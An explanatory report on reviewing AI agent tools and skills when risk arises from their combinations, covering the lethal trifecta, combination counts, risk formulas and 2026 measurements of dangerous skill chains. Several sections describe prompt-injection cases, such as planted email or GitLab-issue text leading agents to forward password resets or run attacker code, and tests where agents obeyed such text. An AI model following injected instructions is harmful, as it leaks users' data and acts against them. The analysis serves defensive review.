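# Reviewing agent tools when risk grows with their combinations

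## Agent tools, the catalogues that offer them, and what review means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is anything the agent can call to read, change or send something, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a command on the user's computer. People who run agents install many of these tools from catalogues, which are registries, marketplaces and stores like those for phone apps or software packages. Catalogues that review their tools mostly check them one at a time. But an agent can use any of its tools together, and some tools that are harmless alone cause harm when combined.

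### How an agent uses tools

Before any work starts, the program that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, asks each connected tool provider for a list of its tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. Agent frameworks copy these descriptions word for word into the model's context, the running text from which the model works, and according to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) the most common protocol sets no limit on their length or content. When the user gives a task, the model compares it with the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in its inputs. The provider runs the tool and returns a result, which is added to the context. The model reads the result and either picks another tool or answers. Each program has its own rule for when to ask the user before running a tool, as *ProdPilot* (2026) points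 out.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write this loop down formally. Let *h*ₜ be the history at step *t*: the task, plus every call and every result so far. The model's next action *a*ₜ is either a tool with its inputs or a final answer, and the model draws it from a probability distribution that depends on *h*ₜ. A tool call produces feedback *f*ₜ, and the history grows. Leaving out the terms for memory and for the state of the surroundings:

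*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + (*a*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

Whatever a tool returns at step 3 is therefore part of the input to the choice at step 4, and normally to later choices. Because the history includes that output, it can influence what goes into another tool without anyone connecting the two.

### MCP servers and skills

Most tools reach agents in one of two packages. One is the MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before then, *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) recounts, connecting a model to an outside service required code specific to each vendor. A server written to the standard works with any program that supports it. The Model Context Protocol project (2025) opened an official registry of servers in September 2025, and Anthropic has since donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's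 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year.

One MCP server usually offers several tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one. Among the 195 that ran, the median server offered 8 tools and the largest offered 300, so an agent connected to five servers of median size has 40 tools. Tool descriptions alone can fill a substantial part of an agent's context. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, reports that MCP tools once filled 22% of a 200,000-token context in Anthropic's Claude Code, before the company added a way to search for tools instead of loading them all.

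A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. The format dates from October 2025 and is now an open standard. Its central file, SKILL.md, describes what the skill does and when to use it. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found executable code in 44.3% of 48,682 skills from a March 2026 copy of the skill marketplace ClawHub, and only prose in the rest. Prose alone can lead an agent to act, because the agent follows it using whatever access to files, network and command line it already has. A capability is a kind of action that a tool makes possible, such as reading files or sending data out. Skills are hard to judge by themselves because, as Xiong and Zhang (2026) note in *After the Party*, the same text can carry different capabilities on different machines.

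Below, "tool" means either kind of package. An agent's installed set is all the tools it can use in one session. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) describes how projects often list their MCP servers in a short configuration file, and the agent's program connects to each one at start-up. The tools in a set may come from people who don't know each other. *@skills* (2026) found official skills from Amazon's cloud division and Google, as well as skills from thousands of individuals. Catalogues advertise the freedom to combine tools. SkillsMP, the largest index of skills, suggests pairing a skill that reviews code with one that automates the version-control program git, so that the agent reviews changes and then commits them.

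### The agent as the channel between tools

An agent might have two tools, one that reads the user's mail and one that sends mail. A reviewer checking the first tool finds that it fetches messages and transmits nothing, and a reviewer checking the second finds that it sends the text it is given to the address it is given. Both tools rightly pass. The user then asks for a summary of the morning's mail, which includes a message from a stranger with a line asking the agent to forward all password-reset messages to a certain address. If the agent treats that line as an instruction, it finds the messages with the first tool and sends them to that address with the second.

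Neither tool has a fault, and their authors may never have heard of each other. Only the agent connects the two tools, because it took text from one and put text into the other.

The stranger's line is a prompt injection, which is text from outside that an agent receives as data but follows as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses a very similar message as an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The two attacks have much the same cause. A model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's mail as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably identify whose instructions it should follow. Whether a given message succeeds is partly a matter of chance, but the weakness remains. In tests published in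 2026, agents completed most of the attack chains that researchers had selected.

Security engineers describe such cases in terms of sources and sinks. A source brings private data or outside text into the agent's context, and a sink is an action that can do harm with it. The mail reader is a source of both private data and outside text, since a mailbox holds the user's secrets and messages from strangers, and the mail sender is a sink.

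Willison's "lethal trifecta", the best-known rule for spotting dangerous sets, names three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft by anyone who can get it to read their text. The third capability is easy to overlook, because even a tool that only loads an image from a web address can send stolen data out in that address. A single item can have all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open pull requests (proposed code changes) that a stranger could then read. A reviewer looking at that server alone might have noticed the danger. When the same capabilities are spread over two or three items from different authors, a reviewer of any single item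 can't see the whole pattern.

The rule covers data theft but not other kinds of harm. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ClawHub skills that had both passed the marketplace's checks. One inspects projects and issues on the code-hosting site GitLab; the other installs and runs a software project. Instructions planted in a public issue led the agent from the first skill to the second, which ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack used outside text and a powerful action but no private data, so a reviewer who screens only for the trifecta would approve this pair.

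A candidate combination is a set of tools that each passed review but whose joint capabilities match a forbidden pattern of this kind. It becomes a realised combination once somebody has observed an agent use the tools to complete the harmful action. Many candidates may never be realised, because a model may have no reason to use the tools in that order or may ignore the planted text.

### How large the catalogues are

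Li and colleagues report that in June 2026 SkillsMP indexed over 1.9 million skill files and ClawHub hosted over 65,000 skills. Both were much larger by November, according to *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). There are two good series of counts for the official MCP registry, one from Afsar and one from Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026). AgentMarketIndex, a commercial tracker, gives a more recent figure in *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*.

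| Catalogue | Date (2026) | Items listed | Counted or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP | June | over 1.9 million | Li and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | November | over 4 million | Chen and colleagues |
| ClawHub | 20 March | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 22 June | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | November | over 85,000 | Chen and colleagues |
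| Official MCP registry | 30 April | 3,510 | Bharti |
| Official MCP registry | 14 July | 16,548 | Afsar |
| Official MCP registry | 22 August | 24,135 | Afsar |
| Official MCP registry | 5 December | 78,140 | AgentMarketIndex |

The December figure of 78,140 servers is uncertain because it rests on one tracker. The registry gained about 195 servers a day between July and August, and it would have had to gain more than 500 a day to reach that figure by December, which is possible. The ClawHub figures for November are better supported, because the crawl behind *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) collected 85,130 skills. The March copy of ClawHub has 48,682 skills, but Xiong and Zhang reconstruct 33,399 listings for that month, perhaps because the copy kept skills that the site had dropped.

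Not every listed item is a distinct, working tool. *GitSkills* (2026) records 3.8 million SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories in July 2026, but only 1.9 million different texts. SkillsMP draws its files from GitHub, so a similar share of its 4 million are probably copies. Of the 400 servers that Afsar tried, 37.5% never started, and another 13.3% needed credentials. However, servers can also be found outside the official registry. Tounoussi and colleagues searched five directories, six package registries and public code, and by June 2026 had found 78,302 candidate server projects, some of them false positives. Even after a large allowance for copies, broken servers and false positives, there are tens of thousands of servers and more than a million skills, and most of these tools are under a year old.

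### What a reviewer approves and what an agent runs

A per-tool review examines one tool by itself and gives a verdict on it. ClawHub, for instance, scans each submitted skill and labels those that pass as clean. Reviewers of MCP servers may have less to examine. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the official registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. To learn what a server's tools do, a reviewer must read its code or run it. Servers can attach optional labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. These would help reviewers work out what a set of tools can do together, but Afsar found no such labels on 58.8% of tools.

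An agent runs with an installed set of tools, which is assembled after the review, on someone else's machine. The set can draw on several catalogues with different rules. There isn't necessarily a second check at run time. In the agent workflow that Li and colleagues describe, the agent verifies that it may call each skill, but never that it may pass one skill's output to another.

Increasingly, the agent may also choose the set of tools. Chen and colleagues built a system that does this. Given a short request for a script to turn Excel sales records into a monthly chart, it split the request into seven requirements, retrieved 24 candidate skills from four marketplaces, and returned a bundle of three that together covered most of the job. The researchers say that they do not consider security at any step of their procedure, and that a bundle can contain skills that nobody checked under a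 common standard. Nobody has approved such a bundle as a whole, even if each skill in it was approved individually.

Reviewers get through tools at a rate that grows roughly with the size of their team, but the number of combinations agents can make from those tools grows far faster. Which review designs can keep up with that growth, and what do the others leave unchecked?

### Older catalogues as evidence

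Agent catalogues are too new to provide enough evidence on this alone, but four older kinds of catalogue have received very large numbers of submissions for a decade or more: software package registries such as npm, PyPI and Maven Central, browser extension stores, phone app stores, and marketplaces for plugins that extend a larger program. Package registries have added signing, proof of where a package was built, and automated malware review. Kraishan finds that the MCP registry largely lacks these safeguards.

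Agents differ from all four because a language model decides at run time which parts connect. A programmer who uses a package writes the call to it, and anyone with the code can trace that call. Browser extensions interact where they touch the same page or where their developers wrote code to exchange messages. Phone apps pass data to each other along routes they declare to the operating system, and the user often picks the receiver. A plugin attaches at points its host program defines. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between the largely fixed call patterns of traditional applications and agents that chain tool calls as they go. No compiler checks the model's choice, and text the model reads, such as a sentence in an e-mail, can change it.

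The older catalogues are a good guide to workloads, including how many submissions a team can handle, how long a queue becomes and how much a scanner misses. They are less helpful for reviewing combinations, because a reviewer of ordinary software can often find a connection in the code before anyone runs it, but the connections between an agent's tools may not exist until the model makes them.

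## Counting combinations and estimating how risk grows

The number of combinations of *n* tools depends on what counts as a combination. The smallest is a pair. Each of the *n* tools can go with *n* − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Similar reasoning gives *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the number of pairs and multiplies the number of triples by about eight.

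Counts of pairs and triples ignore order, but reading a file before sending an e-mail is different from reading it afterwards. An agent that makes *k* calls, choosing from *n* tools each time with repeats allowed, has *n*ᵏ possible chains. Ruling out repeats lowers the figure a little without changing how it grows. The largest count includes every subset of the tools. Each tool is either in a subset or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ subsets, and adding one tool doubles the number.

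| Tools | Pairs | Triples | Ordered chains of three different tools | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 720 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 6,840 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 117,600 | about 1.1 quadrillion |
| 12,230 | 74.8 million | 305 billion | 1.8 trillion | a number with 3,682 digits |

### Catalogues and installed sets

The last row uses the 12,230 tools that Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected from 1,360 real MCP servers in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. Each function that an agent can call counts as one tool, so a single server may add dozens. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public MCP tools up to February 2026, which make 15.7 billion pairs. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) uses a copy of the skills.sh marketplace with 133,149 skills, which make 8.9 billion pairs.

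Reviewing so many pairs by hand is impractical. Zhao and colleagues spent 71 hours checking what their 12,230 tools could do, or about 21 seconds a tool. At the same speed, checking every pair would take about 436,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work for one person, and that doesn't include triples.

Most of those pairs will probably never occur, because two tools can combine only if one agent has both. For the person who runs an agent, *n* is the number of tools installed. Arcade, which sells software for running MCP tools, repeats an example from Anthropic in which five common servers bring 58 tools. Willison counted 93 in GitHub's server alone in August 2025. Many sets are smaller. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of four skills among well-starred code repositories with more than one skill. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments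 reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that only 50.8% of developers had any MCP server installed and 22.8% had any skill.

Ten to fifty tools is a reasonable working estimate for an agent with connected servers, which gives between 45 and 1,225 pairs. A company could use a program to check every pair. A catalogue operator can't narrow the count this way, because any pair in the catalogue might appear in some user's set.

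### Twenty tools and sixty dangerous triples

Suppose an agent has 20 tools. Five read private data, four bring in outside text, three send data out, and eight do none of these things (such as a calculator or a tool that formats dates). The 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A triple needs one tool from each of the three risky groups to complete Willison's trifecta, and 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 triples meet that condition. The other 1,080 lack at least one of the capabilities, so a reviewer looking for data theft can skip them.

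Order also matters, because a chain is dangerous only if the agent reads both the private data and the planted text before it sends anything. The sending tool must therefore come last. Two of the six possible orders satisfy this, so 120 of the 6,840 possible chains are dangerous.

Quoting 2ⁿ as the size of the review problem greatly exaggerates it. Of the 1,048,576 subsets, 833,280 (79%) contain the whole trifecta, but each of those contains at least one of the same 60 triples. A company that makes the 60 triples safe has therefore made all 833,280 subsets safe from this kind of theft.

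What one more tool adds depends on its kind:

| Tool added to the 20 | Triples in all | Triples that complete the trifecta |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing added) | 1,140 | 60 |
| Reads private data | 1,330 | 72 |
| Brings in outside text | 1,330 | 75 |
| Sends data out | 1,330 | 80 |
| Does none of these | 1,330 | 60 |

A new sender can combine with any of the 5 × 4 pairs of private reader and text source, so it adds 20 dangerous triples. A new private reader can combine with only 4 × 3 pairs of text source and sender, so it adds 12. Adding a tool with the scarcest capability always creates the largest number of dangerous triples. A harmless tool adds 190 triples to the total but no dangerous ones.

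Tools with several capabilities add more risk than the table shows. A web browser that loads strangers' pages and submits forms is both a text source and a sender, so pairing it with any one of the five private readers completes the trifecta. A tool that runs arbitrary commands may have all three capabilities by itself.

Reviewers need to count other patterns of harm separately. The GitLab attack described earlier required outside text and a tool that installs and runs software, but no private data. If one of the eight remaining tools could install software, it would form a dangerous pair with each of the four text sources, but the trifecta count would stay at 60.

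### From counts to probabilities

A count of candidate combinations gives no idea how often an agent will carry one through. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, offer a simple model for getting from one to the other. They draw the skills available to an agent as points in a graph. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if A's output can affect whether or how the agent uses B. The arrows depend on the task. A skill that lists files may supply the material for a reporting skill in one task and have nothing to do with it in the next. A path is a sequence of skills that follows the arrows, and its risk is

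*r* = *a* × *q*

where *a* is the chance that the agent follows the path at all, and *q* is the chance of harm once it has done so. For *N* paths with average risk *r*, the chance that at least one of them ends in harm is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

The term 1 − *r* is the chance that a single path does no harm. Raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that all *N* paths are harmless, and subtracting that from 1 gives *R*, the chance that at least one does harm. In a densely connected graph, the number of paths with *k* skills grows roughly as *n*ᵏ, so *R* can become large even if *r* is tiny.

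If, for illustration, each of the 60 dangerous triples had a 1% chance of ending in harm during a task, *R* would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. Adding one more sender would raise *N* to 80 and *R* to 55%. If each triple's risk were 0.1%, the extra sender would raise *R* from 5.8% to 7.7%.

In the formula, *r* and *N* must come from the same group of paths. An easy mistake is to measure *r* on a few triples chosen because they look dangerous, then set *N* to 1,140, the total number of triples, which gives 99.999%. The true average of *r* over all 1,140 triples is much lower because 1,080 of them contribute nothing, and with that average the formula again gives 45%.

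The multiplication also treats the paths as independent, which they are not. Xie and colleagues call the formula a "risk-accounting approximation rather than an independence claim about real failures". In the example, all 60 triples run through the same three senders, and one model decides about every step. A model that ignores planted instructions in one triple will probably ignore them in most others. If the triples always succeeded or failed together, *R* would be 1%, the same as for a single triple. If no two of them ever succeeded in the same task, *R* would be the plain sum, 60%. The same *r* and *N* are therefore consistent with any *R* from 1% to 60%, including the formula's 45%. The formula is more useful for comparing two versions of a set than for predicting how often an agent will do harm.

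There are few measurements of *a*. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 87 tasks, each with skills chosen to suit it, but didn't tell them which skills to use. It tested 18 pairings of a model with an agent program and counted the trials in which the agent opened a supplied skill. Failing to find a skill was usually not the main obstacle, and many failures came after the agent had opened one. But this is a favourable case, because the skills were matched to the tasks. In a much smaller test, *mimeo* (2026) installed skills distilled from the public work of well-known AI researchers, and the agent opened the skill in 5 of 16 runs (31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 56%). The agent judged relevance from a short description, and a researcher's general outlook may not look relevant to a code review.

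A path needs several such decisions. Lee and colleagues point out that if an agent opens each of four skills with probability 0.6, independently, it opens all four only about 13% of the time. They have planned 20,400 trials to measure the real rates and find out what changes them. With three skills, the rate in *mimeo* would give about 3%, while a hypothetical agent that opened each skill 99% of the time would give about 97%. The value of *a* could therefore be almost anything until someone measures it for the set in question.

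Rates from ordinary tasks may also be a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker's text can name the next tool, so the agent doesn't have to work out that the tool is relevant. As for *q*, Xie and colleagues' benchmark, SCR-Bench, tests how often agents reach a harmful result when they have two skills together rather than one.

### Testing the best-known estimate

The most widely quoted figures on how risk grows come from Pynt (2025), a company that sells security products for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* explains how Pynt judged 281 popular MCP setups, taken from public documentation and well-known open-source frameworks. Pynt rated a setup "high-risk" if it both exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code or writing files, and processed input from an untrusted source, such as e-mail or web pages.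 By that standard, 9% of single servers were high-risk, and the published figure rises to 36% for two servers together, 52% for three, 71% for five and 92% for ten.

According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the figures for several servers are estimates, and Yosef did not disclose the formula. Pynt's release, however, reads as if the researchers had found the three-server result in working systems. The estimates can be compared with several simple models.

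If each server had an independent 9% chance of being dangerous and combinations added no risk, the chance of danger would be 1 − 0.91³ = 25% with three servers and 61% with ten. Pynt's figures of 52% and 92% are well above these, so combinations must account for much of the rise. Suppose instead that all the risk came from pairs of servers, each pair with the same independent chance of being dangerous. Three servers make three pairs, so each pair would need a chance of about 22% to reach 52%. Ten servers make 45 pairs, which would raise the figure above 99.9%. Pynt's 92% lies between the two models' results for ten servers. This would be expected if a few servers take part in most of the dangerous pairs, because a set without those servers is safe however many pairs it contains.

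Pynt also published how common each trait is: 72% of the setups expose a sensitive capability, 13% accept untrusted input, and 9% do both. A set of servers drawn at random escapes the high-risk label if none of its servers accepts untrusted input, or if none exposes a sensitive capability. Let *u* be the share of servers without untrusted input, *s* the share without a sensitive capability, and *b* the share with neither trait. The chance that *n* servers have both traits somewhere among them is then

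1 − *u*ⁿ − *s*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ

The last term is there because the two subtractions both remove the sets in which every server lacks both traits.

The result depends on whether the shares overlap. If they don't, 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% have only untrusted input, 9% have both and 6% have neither, so *u* is 0.78, *s* is 0.19 and *b* is 0.06. These values reproduce Pynt's whole curve to the nearest percentage point. But according to the release, the 9% "combined both above traits", which puts those servers inside the 72% and the 13%. On that reading, *u* is 0.87, *s* is 0.28 and *b* is 0.24, and the curve is much lower.

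| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent servers | Independent pairs, fitted at three servers | Shares as separate groups | Shares as overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | no pairs | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 91% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | over 99.9% | 92% | 75% |

An exact match at five points is strong evidence that Pynt calculated the curve from the trait shares rather than observing it in installed sets. Either the release describes the shares loosely and the curve is right, or the shares overlap as described and Pynt counted the 9% twice. Readers can't tell which without the underlying data, and the right figure for ten servers could be 75% rather than 92%.

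Under either interpretation, the model assumes that people pick servers at random from the 281, but real users pick servers that suit their work. A developer might be more or less likely than chance to want both an e-mail server and a command line, which would shift the curve.

The meaning of the figures changed as they spread. Yosef's page labels them "high-risk", which means only that both traits are present. Pynt's release calls the same 9% an "exploitation risk", and another Pynt page says that ten plugins push "the exploitation risk to 92%". VentureBeat, a technology news site, then reported a "92% probability of exploitation". Exploitation also requires an attacker's text to reach the agent and the agent to act on it. If 92% of sets were high-risk, a hostile message turned up in one session out of a thousand, and the agent obeyed it one time in three, there would be about three successful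 attacks in 10,000 sessions. Those rates for messages and obedience are invented, but any realistic ones would put the probability for a session far below 92%.

In Pynt's own figures, risk grows more slowly as servers are added, although VentureBeat also wrote that the threat "compounds exponentially" with each one. The second server adds 27 percentage points and the third adds 16, while servers six to ten add about four each. But the number of high-risk pairs keeps climbing. If 36% of pairs are high-risk, three servers contain about one such pair on average and ten contain about 16. A set that is already high-risk can therefore keep getting worse while Pynt's percentage hardly moves.

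Pynt carried out some real attacks. In one, an agent fetched a web page written by the attacker and passed its contents to a tool that ran them as commands. In others, a crafted e-mail and a crafted Slack message led to similar results. These attacks show that such combinations can be exploited in practice, but they don't show how often.

### Sources and sinks in a real catalogue

Zhao and colleagues counted the tools with each capability rather than counting combinations directly. A language model labelled each of the 12,230 tools from its description, three reviewers checked the labels, and the team then ran the tools to test whether they behaved as labelled. They confirmed that 487 tools bring in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out. Only 19 tools do more than one of these. Multiplying the three counts gives about 37.6 million dangerous triples, each containing one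 tool from each group, or roughly one in 8,100 of the 305 billion triples in the catalogue.

The counts are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers needed credentials that were hard to get. Before the live tests, the researchers marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky. Even if every one of those tools really had exactly one of the three capabilities, split evenly, there would be 6.7 billion dangerous triples, or 2.2% of all triples.

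Even if only one triple in 8,100 is dangerous, many agents can have a dangerous set of tools. If an agent's 20 tools were chosen at random from this catalogue, the chance that they included all three capabilities would be about 7%. With 40 tools it would be about 28%, because 40 tools contain nearly nine times as many triples. These percentages are only a rough guide, since nobody installs tools at random and a server's tools arrive together.

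The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as tools are added, which is usually what people mean when they call the problem "combinatorial". But the number of dangerous combinations depends on how many sources and sinks there are, and a reviewer can count those by examining tools one at a time. Zhao and colleagues spent 71 hours checking the labels, after which a single multiplication gave the number of dangerous triples.

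The product can still grow quickly. If the 20-tool agent doubled its tools and kept the same mix, its dangerous triples would rise from 60 to 10 × 8 × 6 = 480. That eightfold increase is close to the growth in all triples. If it kept its three senders and doubled everything else, it would have 240 dangerous triples. Without a sender it would have no dangerous triples, regardless of its other tools, which is why some designs restrict the sinks.

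Stein sorted MCP tools by whether they read data, reason about it or act on the world outside the agent, and used downloads to estimate how much people use each kind. By this estimate, the share of use going to tools that act rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove the rise, and such a tool can be both a source and a sink. Not every tool that acts can leak data, and many only edit files. But if sinks become a larger share of what agents install, the number of dangerous combinations will grow faster than it would from the catalogue's growth alone.

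Some harmful combinations fall outside the count. In what Xie and colleagues call trust transfer, an agent installs something harmful that it would otherwise have refused, because a skill that reviews other skills for safety approved it. The reviewing skill need not read private data, bring in a stranger's text or send anything out. A reviewer who labels tools only by those capabilities would put it among the eight harmless ones.

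## Measuring how many combinations are dangerous

Multiplying the number of sources by the number of sinks gives the number of candidate combinations, but some candidates are based on wrong labels, and an agent may never carry out many of the others. In 2026, three research groups tried to find out how many are really dangerous. One counted pairs of skills that together have a dangerous mix of capabilities. Another traced how an agent could pass data from one skill to the next, and the third gave agents prepared pairs of skills and recorded the results.

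### Pairs with a dangerous mix of capabilities

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a measurement framework called SkillReact and applied it to ClawHub. They tried to download 5,128 skills and got 1,520. A program searched each one's code and prose for eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment variables (settings that often include passwords), starting other programs, using credentials, and collecting information about the system.

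The researchers defined ten forbidden patterns, each consisting of two or three of these capabilities. For example, the data-theft pattern combines reading files with sending data out. The first check removed any skill that matched a pattern by itself. This eliminated 869 skills, more than half, and left 651, which form 211,575 pairs (651 × 650 ÷ 2). The program then pooled the capabilities of the two skills in each pair, compared them with the patterns, and flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. About 72% of the flagged pairs matched the data-theft pattern, because skills that read files and skills that use the network are both common.

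Wang and colleagues treat 22.25% as an upper bound. They designed the program to miss as little as possible, so it counts a capability even where a skill only mentions it. For example, the line "no API keys needed" can mark a skill as one that uses credentials. Even when the labels are correct, there may be no sensible task in which one skill's data would reach the other. None of the eight capabilities covers bringing in outside text, so a flagged pair may give a stranger no way to reach the agent. The bound applies only to pairs and to these ten patterns, so any harm that requires three skills would be additional.

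The labels are very noisy. For 50 skills, the researchers compared the program's labels with those of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average over the eight capabilities was 0.17. Agreement was highest for sending data out, at 0.50, but hardly better than chance for reading files, at 0.03. Reading files is half of the data-theft pattern.

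Zhao and colleagues got better labels by using a language model to assign capabilities to MCP tools. Human reviewers upheld 85.5% of the capabilities it assigned, and the model found 98% of those the reviewers accepted. Even so, when the team ran the tools marked as potentially risky, only 1,062 showed a risky capability, or 19% of the marked tools and 8.7% of all the tools collected. Some of the rest may have failed for lack of credentials.

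Wang and colleagues audited 200 of SkillReact's flags, 20 for each pattern, to find out how many were right. Each flag was a pair of skills and one pattern that the pair matched. Two language models judged each flag first, and then a person gave the final verdict. A flag was valid only if the skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible. Of the 200 flags, 39 were valid. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurs in the full results, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all flags were valid (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

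Converting this into a share of pairs takes an extra assumption, because one pair can match several patterns. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches, and 18.2% of those is about 14,400 valid matches. If every dangerous pair had exactly one valid match, about 14,400 pairs would be dangerous, or 6.8% of the total. If each pair's matches were instead all valid or all invalid, and pairs with many matches were no likelier to be valid, 18.2% of the flagged pairs would be dangerous, or about 8,600 pairs and 4% of the total. The true share could be lower than 4%, since valid matches may cluster in pairs that match several overlapping patterns. It could also be higher than 6.8%, because that upper limit is an estimate. At the top of the confidence interval, the limit would be about 10%.

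The result depends heavily on a few verdicts. The data-theft pattern accounts for 43% of all matches, and the auditor upheld only 2 of its 20 sampled flags. If the auditor had upheld two more, the overall rate would have risen from 18.2% to 22.5%. One person did the whole audit and saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The auditor never overruled the models on the 159 flags where they agreed. The models may have been right, or the auditor may have deferred to them. Wang and colleagues name this as a weakness and call for a second auditor who doesn't see the models' answers.

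A rate of 4% would matter even for small sets of installed skills. Lee and colleagues found a median of four skills in code repositories with more than one skill. Four skills make six pairs, so a random set of four would contain 0.24 dangerous pairs on average. A random set of ten has 45 pairs and would contain 1.8 dangerous ones on average. "Dangerous" here means only that a reader found the harm plausible, not that an agent did anything harmful.

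### Routes that an agent could follow

Li and colleagues set a stricter test. Their analyser, KnotScryer, took 13,598 skills that carried ClawHub's clean label on 18 May 2026. For each skill it recorded what data goes in and comes out, who can see the output, and what the skill changes. It then drew a connection from one skill's output to another skill's input only if four conditions held:

- The two are compatible, so that the second skill can use the type of data the first one produces.
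- The output is observable. The agent must see it, for example as a tool result or a file in its workspace. A log that a skill keeps to itself doesn't qualify.
- The input is controllable, which means that the agent can supply it. One skill failed here because it needed a login token that the agent had no way to provide.
- The connection is evidenced. Something in each skill's own files must support the claims about what the agent can see and supply.

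A connection of this kind is often harmless, as when one skill fetches a document and another summarises it. KnotScryer therefore looked for routes that start from private data, untrusted text or code and end in a forbidden action. It covered four kinds of harm: data theft, outside text that takes control of the agent, unwanted code execution, and false information written into the agent's memory or settings. It dropped any route where a skill cleaned the data or required authorisation. It then sent a simulated marker along each remaining route to see whether it would reach the end, and a language model judged whether a single plausible task could lead an agent along the whole route. This left 612 routes.

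The researchers tested every chain in an isolated network, with three agent programs and three models. The user's instruction triggered only the first skill in each chain. Text planted in the outside source that this skill read had to trigger the others. On average, agents carried out 79.2% of the chains.

| Share of the 612 chains carried out | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
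| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The agent program mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.5 had both the lowest rate, in OpenClaw, and the highest, in OpenCode. OpenClaw passes some skill calls through a gateway and blocks certain network requests, which Li and colleagues think explains its lower average. But Sonnet 4.6 did far worse in OpenClaw than in the other two programs, so these protections don't help every model.

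Each agent had up to two tries at a chain, and one success was enough, so 79.2% is too high as an estimate for a single session. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 0.792, and *p* is about 54%. If some chains nearly always work and others rarely do, the single-try average is between 54% and 79%.

Li and colleagues also ran KnotScryer on the 1,062 most popular skills alone and found 13 candidate chains. A simpler method, which connects skills whenever their data types match, produced 1,047,207 connections among the same skills. The four conditions cut these connections by 85.3%, to about 154,000, and the search for forbidden actions and the final checks then reduced those to the 13 chains. Each of the 13 was carried out by at least one agent program using GLM-5.1.

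There are probably far more than 13 working chains among those skills. Another simple method, which pairs any skill tagged as a risky source with any skill tagged as a risky sink, produced 829,462 candidates. The researchers tested a random sample of 500 with GLM-5.1, and the agents carried out 40.8% in Hermes, 7.0% in OpenClaw and 1.6% in OpenCode. Even at the 1.6% rate, about 13,000 of all the candidates would work, although several may involve the same two skills.

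Loosening KnotScryer's own rules supports the same conclusion. Without the condition that the agent must see the output, it found 126 chains instead of 13, and agents carried out 40% of them, or about 50. Nearly every entry on the strict version's short list is real, but the length of that list is a poor estimate of how many dangerous combinations exist. Li and colleagues say they cannot measure what share of all working chains they find.

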